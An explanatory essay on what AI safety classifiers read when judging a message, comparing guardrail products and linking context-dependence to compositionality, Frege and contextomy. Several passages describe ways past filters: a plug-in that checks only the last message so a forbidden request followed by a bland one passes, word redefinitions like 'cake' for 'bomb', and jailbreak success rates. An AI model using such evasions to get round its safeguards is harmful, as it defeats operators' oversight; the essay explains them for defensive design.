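# Isolated requests and surrounding dialogue: compositionality, context and the verdicts of AI safety classifiers

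## What a safety classifier reads when it judges a request

A safety classifier is a model that reads text passing through an AI chat system and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots place classifiers around the model that answers users, to catch material their policies forbid, such as requests for weapons, threats and encouragement of self-harm. Engineers also call them guard models or guardrails. A classifier can read a message alone or with the conversation around it, and its verdict may differ because a short question often depends on earlier messages for its subject. Philosophers and linguists have long argued over how much the meaning of an expression depends on its parts and how much on its surroundings. Anyone who builds a classifier has to settle a practical version of that dispute, usually by deciding what text to send it.

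A message has two kinds of context. Its co-text, or verbal context, is the words around it, such as the earlier turns of a conversation (a turn is one message by the user or the assistant). Its situational context is the facts outside the text, including who is asking, where, and why. A chat system can store and reread the co-text, but it seldom has any direct record of the situation.

### The parts of a chat system

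The assistant model is the language model that writes the replies, and its developers have trained it to refuse some requests. An input filter is a safety classifier that reads the user's message, typically before the assistant model answers. An output filter reads the reply. Some systems add a conversation monitor, which reads the conversation as it unfolds and flags the point at which it looks harmful.

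AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a March 2026 post from Amazon's cloud division, describes how the company's product Bedrock Guardrails usually works. The guardrail first checks the user's input. If it blocks the input, the user receives a message that the developer wrote in advance. Otherwise the assistant model generates a reply, and the guardrail checks that too before the user sees it. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a developer has banned the topic of heavy metal. A user who asks for a heavy metal playlist receives the message "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music", and the log shows zero tokens (words or pieces of words) processed, because the assistant model never ran. To the user this looks like a refusal by the assistant, but it came from the guardrail.

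Classifiers can check a reply before it is finished, and some check only selected content. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scores a reply token by token as the assistant model writes it, and flags the reply once two tokens in a row look unsafe or doubtful. The surrounding software can then cut the reply off partway. OpenAI has a slower internal classifier that reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), smaller and faster classifiers select what that model examines, and it sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait.

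These outer layers can make a large difference. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its assistant model at the time, 86% of them succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with an input and an output classifier in place. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

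### From a score to a refusal

Many classifiers return a number. The model behind OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm, a score between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence that the text belongs there, along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the score as a signal for their own policy, and developers write the rules that turn it into an action. In sample code from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, the chatbot declines when the violence score is above a threshold of 0.5. The Amazon tool described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns only scores, and the developer decides whether a high score should block the message, trigger a retry or prompt a human review.

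Other products offer named settings instead of a numeric threshold, and the names can mislead. In Bedrock Guardrails, a "high" filter strength means a low threshold, so the filter blocks even text it classifies as harmful with low confidence.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a classifier receives 50 harmful messages and 950 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 40 of the harmful messages and 19 of the harmless ones, so recall is 40/50, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the classifier flags 46 harmful messages and 95 harmless ones, which raises recall to 92% and the false-positive rate to 10%. The lower threshold catches six more harmful messages but also flags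 76 more harmless ones, and about two-thirds of the flagged messages are now harmless. Even a low false-positive rate can produce most of the flags when harmless messages greatly outnumber harmful ones.

Moving the threshold cannot settle what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has three labels, safe, controversial and unsafe, and an operator can treat controversial as either safe or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues scored both choices by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On Aegis, a public test set, their mid-sized model scored 90.8 when controversial counted as unsafe and 76.3 when it counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the corresponding scores were 68.3 and 80.7, reversing the order, because the people who labelled the two sets had applied different standards of harm.

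### Receiving text, labelling it, and learning from it

A developer who says that a filter "uses context" may mean that it takes the conversation as input, that it classifies the conversation, or that its makers trained it on conversations. In practice, one of these can be true of a filter without the others.

A safety classifier receives whatever text the developer's code passes to it, while an assistant model normally receives every earlier turn that fits in its window, the amount of text it can process at once. AWS's *Concepts* explains that Amazon's scoring tool can take one message or a whole exchange with each speaker marked. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes software that passes Meta's classifier a single prompt and, optionally, a single reply, though the classifier's own format allows more.

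A safety classifier may receive a whole conversation but judge only part of it. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar, a user of the web-publishing system Drupal, reported that two of its guardrail plug-ins receive the full chat history but inspect only the final message. If a user asks for something forbidden and then adds a bland question, the plug-ins check only the question and let it through. Someone who looked only at what the plug-ins receive would wrongly conclude that they check the whole conversation.

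Training data are harder to pin down because developers describe them loosely. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* mentions single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained on more than 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% replies, and describe no step that builds longer dialogues. They did pair unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to associate the word "make" with harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a similar method for hate speech. It uses sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which count as hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and as safe when it is a black blanket. In both cases, the words that determine the label are in the sentence itself, so this training, though sensible, does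 little to teach a classifier to use information outside the sentence.

There is some direct evidence that models don't always use the text they are given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as safety judges. They describe the standard set-up as giving a judge one request and a safety policy. Adding a short note explaining recent slang or events raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1). But the judges seldom changed their verdicts when the note or the policy contradicted what they had learned in training. The notes were more like dictionary entries than earlier turns of a dialogue, so applying the result to conversations requires some caution.

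### What five current classifiers receive and label

The makers' documentation gives fairly different answers.

| Classifier | Maker | Text it receives | What it labels | Does it read earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | A conversation and a list of harm categories | The last user message or the last reply | Yes, as background |
| Qwen3Guard, generative version | Qwen Team | A conversation and a safety policy | The last user message or the last reply | Yes, as background |
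| omni-moderation | OpenAI | A standalone text or image, or the input and output of a model call | The standalone item, or input and output separately | The guide does not say how they count |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | A policy and the text the developer chooses | A message, a reply or a full chat | If the developer includes them |
| Bedrock Guardrails | AWS | All messages, unless the developer marks passages | Everything, or the marked passages | By default, yes |

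The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* places the conversation between two markers, followed by an instruction to judge "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the assistant. In its worked example, a chat covers the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky. Only the final reply is to be judged, and the exchange about the apple serves as context. When the target is a user's message, the developer must leave out the reply. When the target is a reply, the developer must include the user's message, which makes Llama Guard 4 in that mode an exchange classifier, one that judges a reply together with the input that produced it. The template for the first Llama Guard, in the same document, refers to the user or the assistant "in the above conversation" and doesn't limit the verdict to the last message. Qwen3Guard's instructions use almost the same wording as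 Llama Guard 4's.

Both classifiers judge one message and can read what preceded it. Isolated scoring, by contrast, means judging a message without the dialogue around it. Whether either classifier scores a chatbot's messages in isolation depends on how much of the conversation the chatbot's developer sends it.

OpenAI's two products let the developer decide more of what the classifier reads. The moderation model can classify a single text or score the input and output of a model call separately. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a developer-written policy, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* lists user messages, replies and full chats among the content it can classify. In Mozilla.ai's integration, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the classifier takes a single block of text, so a developer who wants it to read the conversation has to paste that in.

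Amazon openly argues for checking less of the conversation. By default, Bedrock Guardrails checks every message, which AWS calls a common pitfall. In its example, a shop's chatbot is barred from discussing bananas. A customer asks about bananas, is refused, and then asks to book a flight. The guardrail blocks the flight question too, because the banana question is still in the conversation history, and it will keep blocking whatever the customer asks next. AWS therefore advises developers to check only the newest message or a few recent turns, which also saves money and time. Developers mark the text they want checked, and the guardrail skips the rest, although AWS notes that a filter for banned words may still scan it. Strands Agents, a toolkit that works with Guardrails, offers the same choice as a setting in *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, off by default. AWS concedes that some attacks span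 several turns, so it suggests that developers start with one turn and adjust.

The complaint is fair, but the customer is stuck because the guardrail labels everything it reads, so an old offence counts again at each turn. Llama Guard 4's format suggests another remedy, which is to keep the history in view but ask the guardrail to judge only the flight request. The guardrail would still have to reread the history, and the bananas might still affect the verdict, but the earlier turns would be available when they matter.

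### The same question in two conversations

Two users, in separate conversations, send the same message, "How much would be enough?" One is making pasta for six and has asked whether to salt the water, and the assistant has said yes. The other has written that they want to hurt a colleague by putting something in his coffee, and the assistant has declined to help.

A filter that scores the message in isolation receives identical text in both cases. Apart from random variation, it must return the same score, so no threshold can separate the cook from the poisoner. Across a collection of such pairs, recall would always equal the false-positive rate, with both at zero if the threshold is above the score and at 100% if it is below. A larger classifier would do no better, because its input would still lack the information that distinguishes the two requests.

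Other parts of the system may still catch the second user. The input filter could have flagged the previous turn, where the user explicitly said they wanted to hurt someone. The assistant model has both turns in its context window and may refuse again. An output filter may detect the name of a poison in the reply, but a reply such as "about two teaspoons" would fit either conversation, and an output filter that read only those words couldn't tell the conversations apart either. The example is also extreme, since the message has almost no content of its own. Many requests are clear without the previous turn, such as "how to shoplift", which OpenAI gives as an example of a phrase in its category for illicit advice. Real messages fall somewhere between these extremes.

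## Compositionality and the context principle in the study of language

The cook and the poisoner both typed "How much would be enough?" Whether they asked the same question depends on what counts as the meaning of a sentence, which two principles from the philosophy of language address. According to compositionality, the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. According to the context principle, we should ask what a word means only within a sentence. Both are called "Frege's principle", after the German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925).

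### A function from parts to wholes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) centers on the claim that an expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means. "Determine" is used in the mathematical sense that the same structure and the same meanings for the parts allow only one meaning for the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that, in a compositional language, the meaning of a sentence therefore cannot depend directly on anything said earlier in the conversation, or on the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Much of the later dispute concerns the word "directly", because context may still affect the meanings of the parts.

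The American logician Richard Montague put the principle into algebra in 1970. Let *F* be a rule of grammar that joins the expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₖ into a longer one, and let *m*(*e*) be the meaning of an expression *e*. The language is compositional if every such rule has a matching operation *G* on meanings, so that

*m*(*F*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)) = *G*(*m*(*e*₁), …, *m*(*e*ₖ)).

On the left, one joins the words and then looks up the meaning of the result. On the right, one looks up the meanings of the parts and then combines them. In a compositional language, both procedures always give the same meaning.

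In "The marble is under the sofa", one rule of grammar joins "under" to "the sofa". The matching operation combines a relation (being below) with a thing (the sofa) to produce a property (being below the sofa). Another rule joins the subject to the rest of the sentence, and its operation produces the claim that the marble has this property. Meaning depends on structure as well as vocabulary. "The rug is under the chair" and "The chair is under the rug" contain the same words but make different claims.

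An equivalent test is to replace part of a sentence with another expression that means the same and check that the meaning of the whole stays the same. "Sofa" and "couch" are about as close to synonyms as English has. If they mean the same, the operation that handles "under the couch" has the same inputs as it had for "under the sofa", so it must give the same property, and "The marble is under the couch" must make the same claim as "The marble is under the sofa". If the claim did change, something besides the parts and the structure would have to be affecting it.

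Conversely, suppose that swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of a whole. Then one can define *G* for any list of meanings by picking words with those meanings, joining them, and taking the meaning of the result. The choice of words doesn't matter, because the alternatives are synonyms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equivalence between compositionality and the substitution test assumes that every part of a meaningful expression has a meaning of its own. The replaced words must also form a real constituent of the sentence. The British philosopher Peter Geach gave the example "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". It contains the string "Plato was bald", but replacing that string with "baldness was an attribute of Plato" produces nonsense. The test also matches a strict form of compositionality, in which the meaning of each phrase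 depends only on its immediate parts and how they join. A looser form allows meaning to depend on the whole structure, so replacing a single word with a longer phrase may change the meaning without breaking the principle. Without some limit on what counts as a meaning, either form would be empty, because any language could be recast as compositional.

### Frege's rule of 1884

Frege stated the context principle in *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, where he resolved to ask what a word means only in the context of a sentence. He was defending the objectivity of mathematics against writers who wanted to base it on psychology. He thought that someone who asks what "two" means by itself will almost inevitably describe a mental picture, and mental pictures differ from person to person.

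*Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, a 2001 paper by Theo Janssen, discusses several examples of how Frege used the context principle. One is *dx*, the infinitely small quantity in calculus, which nobody can picture. Frege thought it was a mistake to look for a line segment of length *dx*, and proposed to define what whole equations containing the symbol mean. He treated ordinary numbers in much the same way. "There are as many cups as saucers" is true if one can pair each cup with exactly one saucer and have none left over, and this explains the whole sentence without first saying what a number is.

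In Frege's context principle, a word's context is the rest of its sentence. The principle doesn't mention earlier sentences, or who is speaking and why, so it gives less support than its name suggests to the view that understanding a message requires the surrounding conversation.

Taken literally, the context principle conflicts with compositionality. If words have no meanings outside sentences, the function that is supposed to combine their meanings has no inputs. Janssen knew of only one modern theory that largely follows the literal reading, the game-theoretical semantics of the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, and its supporters advertise it as non-compositional.

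Most people who accept both principles read Frege's less literally. The British philosopher Michael Dummett made the most influential proposal, that talk about a word's meaning makes sense only as preparation for talk about the meanings of sentences. Linguists do something similar. Hardly anyone could say what "whether" means on its own, but English speakers agree that if Mary isn't coming and John knows whether she is coming, then John knows that she isn't. A linguist can use judgements like this to work out what "whether" contributes to sentences, treat that contribution as its meaning, and then use that meaning to analyse new sentences.

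Compositionality and the context principle are also logically compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which meanings come first from whether one set of meanings determines another. Even if words have meanings only because they occur in meaningful sentences, there could still be a function from word meanings to sentence meanings. Two things can determine each other, as a circle's radius and area do.

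### What nineteenth-century writers preferred

Janssen's research largely contradicts a common summary of the history, in which nineteenth-century thinkers debated whether compositionality or the context principle was more fundamental and usually chose compositionality. Immanuel Kant had argued that people start with judgements and derive concepts by analysing them, rather than assembling judgements from ready-made ideas. According to Janssen's *Historical mistakes*, this argument had become standard by the late nineteenth century. In 1874, the German logician Hermann Lotze blamed mistaken theories of concepts on the habit of separating a concept from its proposition. Adolf Trendelenburg, an influential mid-century philosopher, had written by 1870 that concepts arise from judgements and judgements from concepts.

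Wilhelm Wundt, better known as a psychologist, agreed that a concept has no existence apart from a judgement, but he still recommended that logicians begin with concepts. He pointed out that chemists describe the elements before the compounds, even though, as he saw it, elements occur only in compounds. Whether the whole or the parts were "preferred" therefore depends on what one means by the word. The prevailing view was that the whole judgement comes first in thought, but Wundt, at least, thought it most practical to study the parts first.

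Frege's readers already knew the idea behind the context principle, which may explain why he gave no argument for it. Whether he later kept the principle is more contentious. Dummett and the American philosopher Michael Resnik held that he gave it up after 1884. Janssen read the writings in chronological order and concluded that he kept it, partly on the evidence of a footnote. In an unpublished paper of 1880, Frege compared the parts of a thought to atoms, which never occur alone. He later added a note that Wundt had used the same image in his *Logik*. The image first appears in that book's second edition, of 1893, so Frege returned to the passage at least nine years after the *Foundations*, apparently without objecting to it.

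In a letter he drafted in 1914 and never sent, Frege did write a sentence that expresses compositionality, explaining that we understand new sentences by constructing their sense from parts that correspond to the words. But in 1919 he again described his method as starting from the thought and splitting it into parts. In 1923 he refused to say that a compound thought originates from simpler ones, because he held that thoughts do not originate at all. Janssen concludes that Frege came close to compositionality in his last decade but never fully adopted it.

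Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence*, see more of a shift in Frege's later publications. They follow Janssen's handbook chapter "Compositionality: Its Historic Context" (2012) in tracing compositionality to the early nineteenth century and finding that Frege explicitly formulated only the context principle. Rudolf Carnap, a student of Frege's, was the first philosopher to state compositionality, and he named it after Frege. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), Janssen has suggested "Carnap's Principle" as a better name.

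### Understanding sentences nobody has said before

The main argument for compositionality, which philosophers call the argument from productivity, appears in Frege's unsent letter. Probably nobody has ever written "Eleven nervous accountants hid the trombone in the bathtub", yet every competent reader of English understands it at once. They must therefore already know something that determines its meaning. The only plausible candidate is the words and grammar of English, so these must determine what the sentence means.

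A companion argument for compositionality starts from patterns in what people understand. Anyone who understands "The soup is cold" and "The tea is ready" will also understand "The soup is ready". The argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch".

Linguists often say that they assume compositionality because it works, and that researchers have found reasonably elegant compositional theories to cover each apparent exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this defense weak, because researchers have mostly asked whether they could keep the principle, and seldom whether they would have done worse without it. It rates the argument from productivity as reasonably strong support for the view that natural languages are largely compositional, though general facts about people's ability to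 understand new sentences cannot rule out isolated exceptions.

They may not even prove that much. The encyclopedia's counterexample is the notation for recording chess games, in which "Bb5" means that a bishop moves to the square b5. A player who has followed the game from the beginning knows which bishop moved, from which square, and whether it was white's or black's, but a player who opens the record in the middle can't tell. So people can understand endlessly many new games although the symbols for a move do not by themselves determine the move.

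One can defend compositionality for chess notation in two ways. Perhaps the meaning of "B" includes a reference to the current position, which makes that meaning more complicated. Or perhaps the line means only that some bishop moves to b5, and the reader infers the rest, which leaves a gap between what the line means and what the reader learns from it. Defenders of compositionality face much the same choice with ordinary sentences.

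### Idioms, quotation and reported belief

Idioms are the most familiar exceptions to compositionality. "He kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, but "He kicked the pail" cannot. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has around 25,000 idioms. One reply is to treat each idiom as a single long word with its own dictionary entry, so that "bucket" isn't a meaningful part of it. This is sensible for many idioms, but it is circular if the only reason for calling something a single word is that its meaning doesn't follow from its parts.

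Quotation poses a different problem for the substitution test. "'Sofa' has four letters" is true and "'Couch' has four letters" is false, even though the two words mean the same. A common answer is that a word in quotation marks refers to the word itself. The quoted expressions then refer to different things, so swapping them does not replace one synonym with another.

Reports of belief are harder. Suppose Carla is learning English and doesn't know that a couch is a sofa. "Carla believes that the marble is under the sofa" may be true while the same sentence with "couch" seems false. Frege proposed in an 1892 paper that words change their meaning inside such reports and refer to their ordinary sense, the way they present a thing. As Janssen points out, this makes a word's meaning depend on its surroundings, and Carnap preferred a system in which it doesn't. Some other philosophers say that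 English has no perfect synonyms, so the substitution test is easy to pass because there is nothing to substitute. Others say that "believes" contains a hidden reference to context. None of these replies has won general agreement.

### "I", "here" and a painted leaf

Who "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, and where "here" refers to depends on where they are. To account for such words, philosophers distinguish standing meaning, which the conventions of the language fix, from occasion meaning, which an expression has when somebody uses it. The standing meaning of "I" is roughly "whoever is speaking". When Ana says "I am here" in Oslo, the occasion meaning of "I" is Ana and that of "here" is Oslo, so she is claiming that Ana is in Oslo, whereas Ben, saying the same sentence in Lima, is claiming that Ben is in Lima.

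Compositionality holds for both standing and occasion meaning. The standing meanings of a sentence's parts determine its standing meaning, and in any given context the occasion meanings of the parts determine its occasion meaning. A counterexample would be a sentence whose occasion meaning changes while its structure and the occasion meanings of all its parts stay the same.

Many supposed counterexamples fail that test. The philosopher John Searle's observation that cutting grass is different from cutting a cake shows only that the meaning of "cut" can vary with the words beside it. It can also vary with the situation. "Cut the grass" may describe a different job to someone who sells strips of turf than to someone who sells lawnmowers. In each case, the meaning of "cut" changes and the meaning of the sentence changes with it. Lasersohn (2012), in *Contextualism and compositionality*, likewise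 holds that the principle is compatible with drastic effects of context on interpretation.

The philosopher Charles Travis devised a harder example. Somebody has painted a brown Japanese maple leaf green. A person sorting leaves for a decoration points to it and says "This leaf is green", which seems true. Another person, trying to identify the species, points to the same leaf and says the same words, which now seem false. The leaf and the dictionary meanings of the words have not changed, and "green" does not seem to be the same kind of word as "I".

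Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore gave the minimalist reply in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They think only a small set of expressions is sensitive to context, chiefly pronouns, words like "here" and "now", and a few adjectives such as "local". One of their tests uses reported speech. If Ana says "I am hungry", Ben cannot report her by saying "Ana said that I am hungry", because "I" would refer to Ben. But he can report the leaf sorter by saying "She said that the leaf is green", whatever his own purposes. On their view, the sentence expresses the same thing both times, that the leaf is green, and speakers use it to convey many further things, about the leaf's surface or its natural colour. If they are right, Travis's examples show variation in what speakers convey with the sentence, but not in its meaning.

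The obvious complaint is that this leaves unclear whether the painted leaf is green. Cappelen and Lepore answered that what makes something green is a problem for metaphysics, which a theory of meaning needn't solve. Their answer is consistent, but it means the content they assign to the sentence may be something neither speaker had in mind.

The French philosopher François Recanati accepts much more influence from context but still keeps compositionality. In his account, context can adjust the meaning of a word before it combines with the others, a process he calls modulation. The meaning of the whole is then a function of the modulated meanings of its parts. When someone says "The ATM swallowed my credit card", the hearer stretches "swallowed" to cover what a machine can do. "Green" would become "green on the surface" for the decorator and "naturally green" for the botanist.

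Recanati's version fits the intuitions about the leaf better, but it leaves more to explain. The argument from productivity was that people can work out new sentences from words and grammar they already know. If they also need to know why the speaker is sorting leaves, someone has to explain how they find that out so reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dependence on the surrounding words, or co-text, from dependence on passing facts about the world outside the text, or situational context. If interpretation depends only on co-text, it is more complicated than semanticists had hoped, but it still follows a procedure. Dependence on situational context weakens the case for compositionality more, because it makes our reliable understanding of unfamiliar sentences much harder to explain.

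### Meanings that change the context

So far context has gone into a sentence and a claim has come out. In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim, working independently, developed theories in which a sentence also changes the context for the next one. This approach became known as dynamic semantics. The linguist Barbara Partee supplied the standard example of why anyone would want it. In a shortened form, a speaker who has dropped ten marbles says one of two things:

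- I found all but one of them. It is probably under the sofa.
- I found nine of them. It is probably under the sofa.

The second version is odd. But the two opening sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, since finding nine marbles out of ten is finding all but one. If the meaning of a sentence were just the conditions under which it is true, it would be puzzling that "it" is easy to understand after one opening but not the other.

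In a theory like Heim's, a context consists of the situations that are still possible given what people have said, together with a record of the things they have introduced and can refer back to. The meaning of a sentence is a function that turns one context into another. Write *c*[*S*] for the context that results when someone utters *S* in context *c*. Two sentences in a row then work like this:

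*c*[*S*₁ *S*₂] = (*c*[*S*₁])[*S*₂].

If we leave out "probably", we can suppose that a hearer starts with three possibilities: the speaker found nine marbles and the last is under the sofa; the speaker found nine and the last is under the rug; or the speaker found only eight. "I found all but one of them" removes the third possibility and adds an entry for the missing marble. "It is under the sofa" then refers back to that entry and removes the possibility that the marble is under the rug. "I found nine of them" also removes the third possibility, but it adds no entry for a missing marble, so "it" has nothing to refer back to.

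Context now has a large role, but the account is still compositional. The meaning of the two-sentence text is a function of the meanings of its sentences, because one applies their functions in order. Compositionality within the sentence was harder to achieve. Critics complained that Kamp's original procedure for building a representation of the discourse was not compositional, and in 1991 Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof published a dynamic logic designed to be compositional.

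The marbles example may prove less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with "They got married. She is beautiful", where hearers understand that "she" is the bride even though nobody has mentioned one. Perhaps hearers can also identify the missing marble in the second version, with more effort, and the two openings have the same meaning.

Still, the dynamic picture gives a clear account of "How much would be enough?" The sentence can have the same standing meaning in both chats, as a function that takes a substance and a purpose from the context. The result is a question about salt after the turns about pasta, and a question about poison after the turns about the colleague's coffee. With no earlier turns, the function has no input, so a reader can tell that the question is about an amount, but not which substance or purpose it concerns.

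### What a sentence means and what a speaker does with it

A complete account of which question a sentence expresses would still leave out part of what speakers do. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that people perform by speaking. Someone who tells a skater "The ice is thin" performs a locutionary act by uttering words with a certain meaning. The speaker may also be giving a warning, which is an illocutionary act. If this frightens the skater into turning back, the speaker has performed a perlocutionary act. The same words, with the same meaning, could instead be a fisherman's complaint or part of a weather report.

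The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a hearer gets from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher doesn't say that the student is bad at philosophy, but the reader concludes that the teacher thinks so. The reader assumes that the teacher is trying to be helpful and knows the student's work, and sees no reason to leave out his philosophical ability except reluctance to put a low opinion in writing. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The teacher could cancel it by adding that the student is also a fine philosopher, without making the original statements false.

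Cappelen and Lepore attribute most of the variation in Travis's examples to what speakers do with sentences, while Recanati attributes much of it to what they say. Their dispute matters most for messages like "How much would be enough?", where context has to supply the content, and less for messages that are already explicit. Suppose a worried parent and the man with the coffee each ask, "How much table salt would make an adult seriously ill?" The sentence has no missing subject and no pronoun to resolve, and a minimalist and a contextualist could agree that it means the same thing in both cases. In Austin's terms, both speakers perform the same illocutionary act, asking a question. They differ in what they intend to do with the answer.

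## What surrounding text adds, and why quoting out of context is wrong

A reader can find out why the man with the coffee is asking about table salt by scrolling up, but only if he has already written about his colleague rather than keeping his plan to himself.

### Co-text and the context of situation

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski introduced the phrase "context of situation" in 1923. He had studied the Trobriand Islanders, off New Guinea, and found that a word-for-word translation of their talk about canoe trips made little sense to anyone who didn't know how they sailed and what they liked to boast about. The linguist J. R. Firth later developed the idea into a general theory of meaning. In a 1965 book on translation, J. C. Catford used "co-text" for the other words in a text and kept "context" for the relevant facts outside it. Many linguists still use "context" for both, and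 add "verbal" or "situational" when the difference matters.

The boundary between co-text and situation is awkward in chat systems because people describe their situations in words. When a user writes "I'm a nurse", the system records the sentence, which becomes co-text for every later message. But the system usually has no record of whether she is a nurse, which is a fact about her situation.

### What the surrounding words supply

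Pronouns often refer to something in an earlier sentence. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, discuss a newsgroup user who quoted the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley on what was "essential to Agnosticism". Huxley's pronoun referred to the principle in his previous sentence, that it is wrong to claim certainty without evidence that justifies it. The user had cut that sentence, so the pronoun seemed to refer to a later remark about what agnostics deny. This made agnosticism look like a purely negative creed, although Huxley had just said it was not.

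People also leave words out when the conversation makes them obvious. "And for a dog?" is clear after "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?", but on its own it could be about a bed, a passport or many other things.

An ambiguous word may have an innocent sense that only the surrounding text reveals. "How do I kill the children without killing the parent?" is an ordinary question after several turns about Linux, where a running program can start others called child processes. Speakers can also deliberately give a word a new sense. Qwen3Guard's training data included "How to make a cake" as a harmless example, but the request is no longer harmless if the user has already written, "From now on, 'cake' means 'bomb'."

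The surrounding text often determines what a speaker is doing with a short reply. "Yes, go ahead" authorises a deletion if the assistant has just offered to delete the backups, but only invites a question if the assistant has asked whether it may ask one. "I'll kill you if you tell her" is a threat in some conversations and a joke in one about a surprise party.

The surrounding text may also include the user's stated purpose. A user who asks which of several locks is easiest to open without a key may have said earlier that she is locked out of her own shed, or that she wants to get into her ex-husband's house.

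The surrounding words also show whether someone is using an expression or only mentioning it, as in "'Sofa' has four letters". Repeating another person's words to report or criticise them is also a kind of mention. A woman who pastes in a message from her former partner and asks whether to show it to the police may have put a death threat into the chat without threatening anybody.

Later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. Walton and Macagno give the made-up example of a reviewer who calls a play the best he has seen all year, then adds that it is the only one he has seen. A filter that judges each message on arrival can read the earlier turns but not the next one, in which the user may explain that he was joking.

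### Contextomy, misquotation and false attribution

People object to quoting out of context when removing words from their surroundings distorts what the speaker meant. This practice is also called contextomy, a word usually credited to the American journalist Milton Mayer, who used it for the truncated Talmud passages that the Nazi editor Julius Streicher printed to stir up hatred of Jews.

Walton and Macagno's clearest example comes from the 1996 US election, when a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying that "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had said this in a 1992 television interview, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim "with a straight face", and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. The aide quoted Gore's words accurately but attributed to him the opposite of his real opinion.

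Misquotation changes the words themselves. In 2009 Barack Obama said people should not assume house prices would rise by 20, 30 or 40 percent every year. The radio host Rush Limbaugh reported him as saying people should not expect rises of 10 or 20 percent over their lifetimes, a much gloomier forecast.

False attribution gives the words to the wrong person. In 1989 Representative Claudine Schneider told a gathering of Republicans that Vice-President Dan Quayle, after a tour of Latin America, regretted not having studied Latin harder at school. She ended by admitting that the story was a joke, but several publications reported it as true. Walton and Macagno say the statement was removed from its communicative setting rather than from the surrounding text. That seems only partly right, since Schneider's admission was part of the surrounding text, and the line was hers, not Quayle's.

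On their account, each of these cases involves somebody unfairly attributing a commitment to another person. A commitment here is a position that others may fairly hold a speaker to. Accuracy is therefore not an adequate defence for Gore's opponents, because they quoted him word for word and still attributed to him a position he had rejected.

### When leaving words out distorts

Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* says that all quotation is out of context in some sense, but uses "contextomy" only for quotations whose meaning changes when the context is removed. It adds that the shorter the passage, the more its context contributes to its meaning, so a one-line chat message is among the passages that depend most on context.

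One workable test is to compare what a reader of the excerpt alone would take the speaker to have claimed, requested or promised with what a reader of the full passage would. The omission distorts if the two readings differ on a point that matters to the quoter's use of the excerpt. Gore's opponents fail this test badly. Omitting only "with a straight face" would have lost some sarcasm but kept his position.

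The same excerpt can be fair or misleading depending on how the quoter uses it. The critic Owen Gleiberman called the opening credits of the 1995 film *Se7en* "a small masterpiece of dementia" but gave the film as a whole a B−. An advertisement for the film quoted him as saying "a small masterpiece". The same three words would have been fair in an article about credit sequences.

People can apply this kind of test fairly consistently, at least with training. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) studied Korean news articles with a quotation in the headline. Annotators compared each headline quotation with the quotations in the body of the article and called it "contextomized" if its meaning had changed and "modified" if only the wording had. In one article, an expert warned that the country might end up like Greece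 if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline dropped the condition and quoted him as saying that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon.

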